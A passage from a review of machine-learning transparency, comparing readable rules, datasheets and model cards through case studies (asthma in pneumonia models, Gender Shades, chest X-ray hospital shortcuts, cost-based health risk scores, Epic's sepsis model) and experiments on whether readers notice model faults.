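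According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the researchers took this rule to the project's doctors, who considered asthma a serious risk factor but thought the pattern in the records was probably real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit might have sent home asthmatic patients who needed intensive care.

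*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains why the project then rejected its most accurate models, which were neural networks. The researchers could have corrected the asthma fault, for example by removing that feature, but they could not tell what similar faults the networks contained. They chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the same pattern, but they could correct it by changing the weight on asthma.

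Caruana and colleagues also fitted a generalized additive model with pair terms to the records of 14,199 of these patients. It had an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression. Its curves showed the asthma pattern again. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk of death, which the original project had not recognised. Caruana and colleagues suspect that patients with these conditions, too, received earlier or more aggressive care.

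A model card would probably not have revealed the fault, even with separate results for asthmatic patients. About 11% of all patients died. Suppose only 5% of those with asthma did, and the model predicted 5%. The card would show accurate predictions, because the asthmatic patients in the test data had received the same intensive care as those in the training data. A doctor deciding whether to send an asthmatic patient home needs to know how many such patients would die without that care, and the hospitals had no such figure.

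A datasheet could have warned hospitals that the outcomes depended on treatment and that the records were unsuitable for deciding whom to treat. Its creators could have mentioned asthma only if they already knew about the pattern. People who were not looking for the pattern found it in the readable rule, though they needed to know that asthma is dangerous to recognize the problem.

Whether the rule is wrong also depends on how the model is used. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, points out that the same model is correct for an insurer, who wants to know how many patients will die given the usual care. It needs repair only if doctors will use it to choose treatments.

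### Face analysis

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that labels a face as female or male. Two existing test collections consisted mostly of lighter-skinned people (79.6% of one and 86.2% of the other), so the researchers gathered photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries. A dermatologist assigned each person a Fitzpatrick skin type. The table gives the share of each group that the software misclassified.

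| | Everyone | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Darker-skinned women made up 21% of the people but accounted for between 61% and 72% of the errors. Microsoft's product misclassified 20.8% of these roughly 270 women, with a 95% interval of about 16% to 26%, so chance cannot explain the gap. Poorer photographs from some African parliaments are unlikely to explain it either, because the gap also appeared in the South African pictures, which were of good quality and included people of many skin types. On these, Microsoft's product misclassified 23.8% of darker-skinned women and nobody else.

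A model card with results for all four groups would have shown the problem to any company thinking of buying the software. Face++ made fewer errors on darker-skinned men than on any other group, but its error rate was 16.5% for darker-skinned people overall and 4.7% for lighter-skinned people. A buyer whose model card gave results only by skin type would wrongly conclude that the software served darker-skinned men badly. None of the three vendors reported results on existing tests of this task or mentioned the training data in its documentation.

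A datasheet for that training data could have warned the developers before they built anything, if someone had counted the darker-skinned women. A vaguer description could have reassured them instead. For example, a datasheet for IJB-A, one of the two older test collections, could truthfully have mentioned that it was designed to be geographically diverse, even though only 4.4% of the people in it were darker-skinned women. Even an accurate count might not identify the cause. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that darker skin may go together with face shapes, or ways of presenting gender, that were rare in the training data.

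Reading the rule would have helped least, because a face classifier multiplies and adds the brightness of thousands of pixels, and no single weight corresponds to skin or sex. A concept bottleneck model might have revealed that the software relied on, say, long hair, but the developer would still have had to test the model on women with short hair to find out how often it failed.

### Chest X-rays

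In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained a neural network on chest X-rays from two American hospital systems, Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health. Its AUC was 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two systems and 0.815 on X-rays from a third system, in Indiana.

Part of the explanation is that 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images showed signs of pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH images, so a network can raise its score by recognising the hospital. A second network, trained only to identify the hospital, was right for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. Technicians put a metal token in the corner of each image to mark left or right, and the tokens differed between hospitals.

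Zech and colleagues found that ranking the images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. A rough calculation from their counts shows why. About 91% of the images with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of those without it came from the NIH. In a random pair with one image of each kind, there is a 0.91 × 0.80 = 73% chance that the image with pneumonia is from Mount Sinai and the other is from the NIH, so ranking by hospital orders them correctly. In another 25% of pairs, both images come from the same hospital, and each tie counts as half. The total is about 0.86.

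The researchers then varied the difference in pneumonia rates between the two hospitals. When they trained a network on 10,000 patients from each, with pneumonia in 5% of both groups, its AUC was 0.739 on the two hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When they raised the rate at Mount Sinai to 9.9% and cut it to 0.1% at the NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on the two hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The Indiana figures are uncertain because only 39 of its images showed pneumonia.

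A datasheet that gave the pneumonia rate for each hospital would have warned a developer about this before training. Other causes would have been harder to document. Mount Sinai's wards and its emergency department used scanners from different manufacturers, and a network could tell the departments apart every time. The researchers learned this only when they looked through the images by hand, so they could not have put it in a datasheet beforehand.

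A model card that gave only the overall AUC of 0.931 would have hidden the network's weaker results at each hospital, which were 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images and 0.733 on the NIH images. When a model scores much higher on combined data than on either part, some of its score probably comes from telling the parts apart. A card with results by hospital would therefore have exposed the shortcut without data from any other hospital. The network's AUC of 0.815 on the Indiana images was no worse than its AUC at either of the original hospitals, so most of the apparent drop came from the inflated overall figure.

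The network had almost seven million parameters, too many for anyone to read. Heatmaps, a post-hoc explanation that highlights the influential parts of an image, did draw attention to the metal tokens. But covering the tokens would not have solved the problem. When Zech and colleagues divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

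Later work has found similar differences between hospitals. *Accurate and intelligent diagnosis of pediatric pneumonia* (2023) compared four standard networks on children's X-rays from two Chinese hospitals. The average F1 score was up to 0.19 lower on the second hospital's images. That hospital also used a more thorough diagnostic method, so part of the difference may come from the labels.

### Health-care costs

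Many American health systems run programmes that give extra help, such as dedicated nurses, to patients with complex needs, and use commercial software to choose the patients. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one widely used product at a large academic hospital. The product calculated a risk score from each patient's insurance claims for the previous year. The hospital automatically identified patients for its programme if they scored above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

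Among patients with scores at the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Black patients were therefore sicker than White patients with the same score. Black patients made up 17.7% of those selected for extra help, and Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that this share would have been 46.5% without the disparity.

The developers had trained the model to predict costs as a proxy label for need. Sick people cost more to treat on average, but the relationship differed by race. Across the whole sample, Black patients had 58% more chronic conditions than White patients, yet their care cost only 12% more. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) attributes this to unequal access to care, which makes White patients more likely to seek treatment than equally sick patients from racial minorities.

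Suppose the hospital could have read the rule and seen that it gave points for past admissions, prescriptions and emergency visits. Every weight would have looked sensible, because all of these predict future costs. The best clue to the fault would have been the unit of the output. Someone who saw a prediction in dollars might ask whether dollars are the right measure, but a "risk score" from 0 to 100 would not prompt that question.

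A model card could also have failed to reveal the fault. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) notes that the cost predictions were equally accurate for Black and White patients. Even a developer that reported accuracy by race would therefore have shown no disparity if it used cost as the outcome. To reveal the fault, the card had to include a comparison of the scores with a different outcome, such as the number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues could make this comparison only because they had the scores, insurance claims and medical records for the same patients.

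The fault came from using cost as the label, which a datasheet would have listed. The developers could have read this before training the product, and hospital managers before buying it. But they would have recognised it as a fault only if they knew that hospitals spend less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. The datasheet would not have included the difference between 4.8 and 3.8 conditions.

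The 2025 work offers a method, AEquity, to look for such a fault in the data itself. It compares how readily a model can learn a given outcome for each group. The researchers applied it to 1,024 patient records, about 3% of those available, half from Black patients and half from White patients. They labelled the records in turn by total costs, avoidable costs and active chronic conditions, and report that AEquity could pick out the least biased of the three, though someone still had to propose chronic conditions as an alternative to cost.

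### Sepsis alerts

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and doctors often struggle to recognise it in time. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large supplier of medical-records software, released a model that recalculates each hospital patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and others at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on about 38,500 stays at their own hospital. They measured an AUC of 0.63, while Epic's information sheet gave 0.76 to 0.83, according to the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

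About 66 of every 1,000 stays involved sepsis. At the hospital's chosen threshold, the model raised an alert in about 180 stays. Only 22 of those involved sepsis, and the model missed the other 44 sepsis cases.

Epic replied that this threshold was low and suited a team that wanted to flag a broad group of patients. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* also quotes the company as saying that hospitals are supposed to tune the model before using it. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms but missed more cases. It could not have changed the AUC, which is calculated across all possible thresholds.

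#### What Epic's customers could see

Epic also denied that the model was secret. It said hospital administrators could see the full formula and its inputs on their own systems, and customers could find accuracy figures and information about training on a company website. If so, hospitals had some transparency of all three kinds, while patients and most outside researchers had none.

The model was a logistic regression, so a hospital could have read its weights. Its inputs included antibiotic prescriptions. A doctor who prescribes antibiotics already suspects an infection, so a prediction that depends on the prescription gives the doctor little new information. A clinician who recognized this could have seen the weakness by reading the formula.

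Information about the training data could have explained it further. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic used 405,000 patient encounters, but this number does not show how the company decided who had sepsis. Singh explained that Epic had relied on billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. The model had therefore learned to predict whether and when clinicians would recognise sepsis.

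Epic measured the model's accuracy against the same definition. Singh called that definition unhelpful but did not say Epic's analysis was wrong. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to the one used by US health authorities and discarded scores that came after a clinician had intervened. A model card could have included their result only if Epic had run a similar test.

#### Later tests, and a second version

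Michigan's figure does not hold everywhere either. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026), outside tests of the first version produced AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a nine-hospital study, whose researchers thought such models might be most useful where patients are less severely ill. Even an accurate model card from one hospital could therefore mislead readers at another about how well the model would work there.

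Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It uses gradient-boosted trees, which are much harder to read than the old formula, and hospitals can train it on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on 227,091 stays at four health systems. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 for the new version and from 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one, and the new version did better at every site. Epic had also changed the label and the training method, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the added complexity alone.

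The results also show how much a model card depends on what its authors decide to count:

- **Threshold.** To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one health system had to set the threshold at 14 out of 100 and another at 37. A hospital that copied its threshold from someone else's card might miss far more cases than it expected.
- **Unit.** At Michigan, 13% of the patients whom the new version flagged went on to develop sepsis. But only about one in 69 of the individual high scores came within four hours before sepsis began.
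- **Exclusions.** Wong and colleagues left out patients who developed sepsis in the first hour, before a blood count was available, because Epic advises against relying on the score at that stage. At Michigan this removed 30% of all sepsis cases.

Wong and colleagues also compared performance by patients' age, sex, race and ethnicity, and found no major differences beyond those associated with how common sepsis was in each group. As of August 2025, more than 100 health-care organisations were still using the first version.

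### How well does the pattern hold?

In these cases, a datasheet would have helped most by revealing causes early, such as the cost label or the unequal pneumonia rates, but it would not have measured the harm. A model card could have reported measurements of the harm, but only for the groups and places the developer chose to test. A readable rule could expose a wrong reason for a prediction, but would usually not have revealed a bad label or people missing from the data. Each of these generalisations has exceptions.

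Caruana and colleagues found a gap in their data by examining their pneumonia model's curve for heart rate, which was high at both ends and strangely flat from 40 to 120 beats per minute. They investigated and found that no patient had a recorded heart rate in that range. The hospitals had apparently treated all such rates as normal and entered them as zero, as they did when nobody had taken a measurement, so 91% of patients had a recorded heart rate of zero. Similarly, the weight on antibiotics in the sepsis model was a clue to a problem with the label.

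A term that looks wrong to a reader can also make a model more accurate for the people the reader wants to protect. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* (2024) examined a risk score that relied partly on patients' family history, which people of different races had underreported to different degrees. Without a term for race, the score underestimated the risk for Black participants. Adding the term made the score better calibrated and raised Black participants' share of the higher-risk half from 66.1% to 74.4%.

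Information about data can sometimes measure a fault as well as suggest one. A reader with four numbers from a datasheet (how many X-rays each hospital supplied, and how many of them showed pneumonia) could have calculated that a model might reach an AUC of about 0.86 by recognising the hospital. The AEquity test likewise needs only a sample of the records, and can be run before anyone builds the final product. But a datasheet fails to suggest causes that its creators are unaware of, as with Mount Sinai's scanners.

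The exceptions for model cards are more troubling, because a card can cover the right group and still give the wrong impression. Results for Black patients would have looked fine if the outcome was cost, as would results for asthmatic patients if the outcome was death after intensive care. Adding more groups to the card would not have helped in either case. Besides measuring harm, a breakdown can point to the cause of a fault, as the separate results for the two hospitals did for the X-ray model's inflated score.

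#### Changes after release

Ananny and Crawford point out that disclosures describe a system at one moment. This applies to all three kinds of transparency, even if nobody changes the model. If a hospital starts to admit older and sicker patients, it can compare them with the patients described in the old documents, but it has to collect new results to learn whether the model's error rate has changed.

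A model can also affect the outcomes that people later use to judge it. An alert may prompt a doctor to order antibiotics and a blood culture. Under the definition that Wong and colleagues used, those orders are part of the evidence for sepsis, so the alert could help make its own prediction count as correct. They found that recorded sepsis rates stayed about the same after the new version came into use, which makes a large effect less likely at their four sites.

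| Fault | Readable rule | Complete datasheet | Complete model card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong reason, such as asthma lowering risk | Yes, to someone who knows the subject | A hint, if it explains how treatment affected outcomes | No, if the test cases share the same bias |
| Group missing from the data | Rarely | Yes, if the creators counted the group | Shows the error rate, if the developer tested the group |
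| Bad proxy label, such as cost for need | At most a hint, from the inputs or the unit of the output | Yes, to someone who knows how the proxy differs from the goal | Only if the developer tested against another outcome |
| Shortcut, such as recognising the hospital | Not in a large neural network | A warning, if it gives outcome rates by source | Yes, if it gives results by source |
| Weak results at a new site | No | A warning, if the site's population is clearly different | Only if the developer tested at a similar site |
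| Change in the population after release | No | No, but it gives a baseline for comparison | No |
| Model's effect on later outcomes | No | No | No |

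## Do people notice faults when shown a model's rule or its documents?

A readable rule or an honest document helps only if its reader notices the faults it reveals. The researchers who questioned the asthma rule were looking for problems and had doctors to consult. Most people who use a model have another job to do, such as approving a loan or finishing a project. Experiments suggest that such readers often miss visible faults, and that extra information can make them trust a bad model more.

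### A formula for apartment prices

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,800 people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. Participants estimated the prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York with help from a linear regression. The simpler version used two features, adding $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot to a fixed amount. The other version used eight features. Some participants could see the formula and others saw only its predictions. Everyone saw the same apartments and, with one exception, the same predictions, so any difference in behavior had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

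In the first experiment, 1,250 people practiced on ten apartments and learned what each had sold for. For each of 12 more, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate of the price. One of the last two was an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The model's prediction was far too high because its formula added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms, which are worth little to someone with one bedroom.

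People who saw the two-feature formula guessed the model's predictions most accurately. But on ordinary apartments they followed those predictions no more closely than people who saw an eight-feature black box, even though the model was more accurate than they were. On the apartment with three bathrooms, people who could see a formula stayed closer to the inflated prediction than people who could not. A group with no model gave lower prices than the groups that had one.

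The harm from seeing the formula was small. The reported test statistics imply a gap of about 0.19 standard deviations in the first experiment and about 0.34 in a second, which used 750 people and scaled the prices down to typical American levels. In a random pair with one person from each group, the person who could not see the formula would have made the larger correction about 55% of the time in the first experiment and 60% in the second, compared with 50% if the formula had no effect.

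In a third experiment, 1,000 participants priced all 12 apartments before they heard about the model, and then saw their own price next to the model's prediction. This time the people who could see the formula corrected the mistake about as well as everyone else. They had probably noticed the three bathrooms while working out their own price.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula's numbers had distracted people from the apartment itself. They tested this in a fourth experiment by showing some of the 800 participants a red message that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. As before, people without the message corrected the model less if they could see the formula, by about 0.36 standard deviations. People who got the message corrected the model more, and whether they could see the formula no longer made a significant difference. For an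 even odder apartment, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet, a difference of about 0.17 standard deviations remained, but it could be due to chance (p = 0.10).

Despite these results, people can still find faults in a readable rule when they look for them. The researchers designed the odd apartments by reading the formula and seeing that its weight on bathrooms was too large for some homes. The participants, by contrast, were trying to price apartments. Similarly, a lender's policy team could find the flaw in the points card that lets through an applicant with ten late payments, while a loan officer adding up the points might miss it. The lender could ask the officer for her own view before showing her the score, and its software could flag unusual applications. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest both measures, as well as hiding the formula until a user asks for it.

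### Charts of an unfair loan model

The apartment formula made mistakes but did not discriminate. Kaufman, Endres and colleagues tested whether people would notice discrimination in a model that recommends loans (*Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, 2025). In one test, the model had recommended loans for 24% of men and 1.4% of women. Because the model was a black box, the 818 participants, most of them not experts in machine learning, saw post-hoc explanations in the form of charts showing how much an applicant's age, sex, education, occupation and working hours had affected the recommendation. Each participant saw seven cases, one of which paired a man with a woman who matched him in every other feature but received a different recommendation.

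Across six types of chart, people who understood the model better tended to trust it less (correlation −0.28). The statistical analysis suggested that understanding the model had led them to see bias, which had reduced their trust. The researchers then compared pairs of surveys that differed in one respect. The table gives the effects in standard deviations.

| Change | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|
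| Adding exact values to a chart that only implied them | +0.22 | −0.26 |
| Using a fairer model with the same kind of chart | −0.33 | +0.44 |
| Using a busier chart for the same unfair model | −0.27 | +0.20 |

People therefore responded to a real improvement in fairness, but a lender could also gain some trust by cluttering the chart without changing the model.

The smaller effects are less certain than they look. Each survey had about 75 participants, and a difference of 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations between groups of that size would usually be within the range expected by chance. Kaufman and colleagues report p-values below 0.001, which suggests they counted each person's seven sets of answers as separate observations.

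The study's measure of perceived bias is also imprecise. The score rose when people disagreed that the model used every feature it should, so merely wanting it to consider credit history would have raised the score. Some participants called even the fairer model discriminatory because sex and age appeared in the chart. It is much easier to notice the word "sex" than to notice that the age of someone's accounts is a proxy for their age.

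Self-interest affected trust more than any change to the charts did. Participants' trust was 1.26 standard deviations higher when they expected the model to give them a loan, or thought it would be right to refuse them. Approved applicants may therefore be poor judges of a lender's model.

The best explanation also depends on the fault. In *Explaining Models*, Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) asked more than 160 Mechanical Turk workers to judge a logistic regression that predicted reoffending from the Broward County data and used race as a feature. Some participants judged a version trained on data adjusted to reduce racial bias. The adjustment moved the weight on Black defendants from 0.177 to −0.036. In the original version, changing only the defendant's race would have changed the prediction for 23 defendants.

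Dodge and colleagues found that some styles of explanation were better at exposing bias across the whole model, and others at exposing unfair treatment of one person. A list of weights shows that race counts against Black defendants in general. To tell whether race decided one man's case, a reader has to work out how close he was to the threshold, unless the explanation shows that a different race would have changed the result. Participants' existing views, including whether they thought a model should ever use race, also affected their judgments.

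### Engineers with a datasheet

The best evidence on datasheets comes from a small experiment in a doctoral thesis, *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics* (Boyd, 2020). Boyd recruited 23 people who worked with machine learning, eight of them students. Each received a request from a fictional jewelry chain that wanted to detect faces in its stores and then recognize repeat offenders and suspicious behavior, along with 171 photographs. Boyd had selected the photographs so that about 71% showed men and 89% showed white people. Participants had about 25 minutes to plan how they would use the data, and said what they were thinking as they worked.

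Boyd randomly chose 11 of the 23 to receive a datasheet as well. It included statements that most users of the website the photographs came from were male and white, and that the people photographed had not necessarily consented. Ten of the 11 opened it without encouragement. Three of them remarked on its length and turned to something else, but came back when they had questions about the data.

The table compares the two groups. The intervals (Newcombe's method for the difference between two proportions) and p-values (Fisher's exact test) are calculated from Boyd's counts.

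| | With datasheet (11) | Without (12) | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raised any ethical issue unprompted | 7 | 4 | 30 (−9 to 59) | 0.22 |
| Raised biased training data unprompted | 5 | 4 | 12 (−25 to 45) | 0.68 |
| Suggested replacing the dataset | 4 | 0 | 36 (4 to 65) | 0.04 |

If the datasheet had no effect, chance would produce a split at least as uneven as 7 against 4 about 22% of the time. The data are consistent with the datasheet making engineers far more likely to raise an issue, but also with it making them slightly less likely to. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one Boyd observed, an experiment would need about 40 people in each group, or about 250 in each group for the difference on biased training data.

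The third row looks stronger, and deciding to replace a bad dataset matters more than mentioning a problem with it. But Boyd recorded many outcomes, so at least one was likely to show a gap this large by chance.

The near tie on biased data may have occurred because anyone who looked at the photographs could see that most showed white men, so the datasheet added little. It could help more with facts that photographs cannot show, such as consent. Four engineers raised their first issue while reading the datasheet, and for two of them it was privacy. But fewer than half of the engineers with a datasheet mentioned biased data unprompted, even though it described the imbalance.

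It is also unclear what the datasheet changed. By the end of the interview, after Boyd had asked directly about ethical or legal issues, everyone without a datasheet had named at least one. The only person who never did was an engineer who had received a datasheet but not read it. Some of those who said nothing earlier may have noticed a problem but thought it was outside their task. If so, the datasheet worked by suggesting that ethics was relevant, and a manager could get some of the same benefit by asking about ethical issues directly.

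One engineer's session fits this explanation. For much of the datasheet, the engineer joked about not caring, then reached the question of whether anyone had studied how the dataset might affect the people in it. The answer was no, and the engineer became uneasy and began to think about matters "beyond the immediate task at hand".

Boyd coded the sessions from screen recordings, which showed who had a datasheet, so her expectations could have influenced what she counted as raising an issue. She ran the experiment in July 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, which may have prompted engineers in both groups to bring up race and policing and so narrowed the gap between them.

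### Explaining training data to the people who use a model

Gebru and colleagues wrote their questions mainly for people who create and use datasets. Anik and Bunt (2021), in *Data-Centric Explanations*, adapted them for users of a finished product. Users could click through questions about how developers had collected the data, whom it covered, what it was suitable for and what errors it contained. After interviews with 17 people, Anik and Bunt dropped the questions about who created, funded and maintained the dataset, because the interviewees had not found the answers useful. Choosing questions this way may leave out something readers need, such as who paid for the data.

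Anik and Bunt showed 27 people explanations for four systems. Nine participants had some training in machine learning, eight had a background in computing or engineering, and ten had neither. Two explanations contained warning signs, such as small samples and unbalanced demographics, while the other two described fairly balanced data.

| Median rating | Balanced data | Data with warning signs |
|---|---|---|
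| Trust (6 to 42) | 31 | 26.5 |
| Fairness (4 to 28) | 22.5 | 17.5 |
| Comfort with the system (1 to 7) | 5 | 4 |

All three differences were statistically significant. But the explanations with warning signs always described software for bail decisions or for recognizing facial expressions, while the balanced ones described software for university admissions or speaker recognition. People may simply distrust a computer that helps decide who goes to jail. No group rated the systems without an explanation, so the ratings do not show whether the explanations raised or lowered trust.

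The interviews are more convincing evidence that readers used the information. Two thirds of participants named demographics as the most influential part, and 12 of the 27 said it gave them a clear picture of possible bias. One person with machine-learning training pointed out that a model built mostly on Canadian applicants could make mistakes about students from elsewhere. People without training also spotted imbalances. Ratings did not differ significantly by expertise, but with only eight to ten people in each group, only a very large difference would have been detectable.

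Five participants said that being given an explanation was enough to make them trust the systems more. A datasheet full of warnings could therefore increase their trust in a system when it was meant to make them cautious.

### True facts that hide a fault

In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) tested what happens when the information is accurate but does not help the reader judge the model. They built a model that predicts whether law graduates will pass the American bar exam. It predicted that every Black man would fail and everyone else would pass.

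The 83 participants, recruited online, each reviewed eight candidates and judged whether they would pass. One group saw the candidate's profile, the model's decision and a note that computer scientists at a prestigious university had developed the model. A second group also saw statistics about the model's accuracy. A third saw all of this, plus short profiles of similar candidates and charts comparing the candidate with others in the training data. The profiles of similar candidates gave their exam results but not the model's predictions for them, which could have revealed the pattern.

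People in the third group agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other two groups. When the model was wrong, they followed it 89.3% of the time, compared with 75.3%. Their average trust score was 25.3, compared with 16.8 in the group with the least information. Both groups that saw accuracy statistics rated the model fairer across races (4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.9). Ratings of gender bias, overall bias and ethics did not differ significantly.

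In the group with the least information, 12 of 28 people commented on a possible problem with race or gender. Fewer did so in the other groups, and nobody in the experiment worked out the model's full rule.

#### Why 93.7% was a bad score

The accuracy statistics included the true figure of 93.7%. This is less impressive than it sounds, because 94.8% of the candidates in the data had passed the exam, so a model that passed everyone would have been right more often.

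Out of every 1,000 candidates, 948 passed and 52 failed, so predicting a pass for everyone makes 52 errors. The discriminatory model makes 63. Each time it predicts that a Black man will fail, it removes an error if he did fail and adds one if he passed. Since the model makes 11 more errors, the Black men who passed outnumber those who failed by 11. For example, if 25 of the candidates were Black men, 18 of them passed and 7 failed, which gives 52 − 7 + 18 = 63 errors.

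The overall figure stays high because the model applies its rule to so few people. The error rates on a good model card would have exposed the rule immediately by showing that the model wrongly fails 100% of the Black men who passed and 0% of everyone else who passed. Correll and colleagues deliberately left out such error rates. Their result is a warning about poor documentation and does not show that a complete model card would mislead people.

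The experiment also cannot show how much the note about the university contributed, because all three groups saw it. The third group received its extra charts and profiles together, so any one of them might have caused most of the effect. The groups were also small, though the difference in agreement was large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation (p = 0.0025).

### Telling people about a model's limits

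In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (explainable AI), Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tested whether a frank statement of a model's limits makes people more cautious. The study used 418 people in Britain and a model that looks for skin cancer. The researchers wanted to measure calibration, or how closely a person's trust matches the model's real performance, and they published their hypotheses and planned analysis in advance.

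Every participant learned how to read the model's output, which consisted of a cancer score, a reliability score and a heatmap. The researchers then divided them into five groups. One group saw no example predictions. Three groups saw two examples each, either both confident, both unconfident, or one of each. The last group saw one of each and also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the result. Everyone then rated 15 cases for trust and estimated how accurate the predictions were.

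People who were warned about the limits trusted individual predictions more than those who saw no examples, averaging 73.1 against 66.8 on a scale from 0 to 100. The difference of 6.3 points has a 95% interval of roughly 1 to 11. Estimated accuracy was also 5.9 points higher, with an interval of about 2 to 10. Both differences remained after the researchers accounted for people's general willingness to trust AI, their knowledge and their familiarity with similar tools. A longer questionnaire about trust in the system as a whole showed no reliable effect.

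The statement of limits may not have caused the rise in trust, because the people who received it had also seen two examples. Their trust was only 1.9 points higher than that of a group that saw the same kinds of example without the statement, and chance could easily explain that difference.

Ventura and colleagues also measured the distance between people's ratings and six benchmarks, such as the share of correct predictions among the cases each person had seen. These distances differed between the group given the warning and the group without examples on three of the six benchmarks for trust and four of the six for estimated accuracy. No other type of introduction reliably affected trust calibration. The researchers consider their hypothesis that stating limits improves calibration partly confirmed. But they do not report in the main text whether the warning moved ratings closer to the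 benchmarks or further away, and a rise of six points is an improvement only for people who had trusted the model too little.

Which of the five sets of cases people happened to see explained about a third of the variation in calibration for the case-by-case ratings, and the type of introduction they had read explained about another 3%. Even so, people's calibration did not improve measurably over the 15 cases.

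Trust might have risen because people took openness as a sign that a system was trustworthy, as Anik and Bunt's five participants did. Whatever the reason, developers cannot assume that people will rely on a model less after reading a list of its limitations. Testing what people do when the model is wrong would be safer.

### What readers want from a model card

Researchers have mostly asked people what they think of model cards. Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Model Cards*, interviewed 10 experts in machine learning, language technology and ethics, and then 20 analysts who used models at work but had no formal training in them. The documentation was for a model that classifies sentences as positive or negative. The interactive version let readers type in their own sentences, upload data and see how well the model did on particular groups.

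The experts thought that ordinary model cards suited engineers better than other readers. One compared them to the summary of an academic paper, and several objected to the jargon. Defining the terms would not be enough. An expert in AI ethics wanted the card to explain "why this matters", and another participant pointed out that people without training do not know which questions to ask. Crisan and colleagues recommend warnings, suggested groups to examine and other prompts that encourage what they call productive skepticism. The red message in the apartment experiment similarly directed attention to the unusual feature.

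Interactivity could help a reader find a fault that the developer had not tested for. Someone who suspected a bias could type in a sentence twice, once with "gay" and once with "straight", and compare the scores. People in the interviews saw value in this, but the interviews don't show how many would think to try it.

In *Toward Patient-Centered AI Fact Labels*, Yoo, Stroud and colleagues (2025) showed 18 people with heart conditions a phone-based label that combined elements of model cards and datasheets. The label covered two fictional products, including a smartwatch app that detects irregular heartbeats. Patients asked for clear and more detailed information, and also wanted to know whether regulators had cleared the product and whether their own clinicians recommended it.

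This is a sensible shortcut for someone who cannot evaluate an accuracy figure, if the regulator or clinician has checked for the faults that matter to the patient. The bar-exam model was also correctly attributed to a university, but that was no evidence that it was fair. Yoo and colleagues did not include a faulty product, so they did not test whether the label would help patients recognize one.

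### Lay people and professionals

Most of the numbers come from lay people, while the studies of professionals are small or rely on interviews.

| Study | Readers | What they saw | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues | 3,800 lay people | A price formula | Correction of large mistakes |
| Kaufman and colleagues | 818 people, mostly non-experts | Charts explaining a loan model | Understanding, perceived bias and trust |
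| Ventura and colleagues | 418 lay people | Examples and limits of a skin-cancer model | Trust compared with performance |
| Dodge and colleagues | More than 160 lay people | Explanations of a reoffending model | Fairness judgments |
| Correll and colleagues | 83 lay people | Facts about a bar-exam model | Agreement, trust and comments on bias |
| Anik and Bunt | 27 people, nine trained in machine learning | Descriptions of training data | Trust and fairness ratings, interviews |
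| Boyd | 23 engineers and students | A datasheet | Ethical issues raised |
| Crisan and colleagues | 10 experts and 20 analysts | Static and interactive model cards | Opinions |
| Yoo and colleagues | 18 heart patients | A label for medical AI | Opinions |

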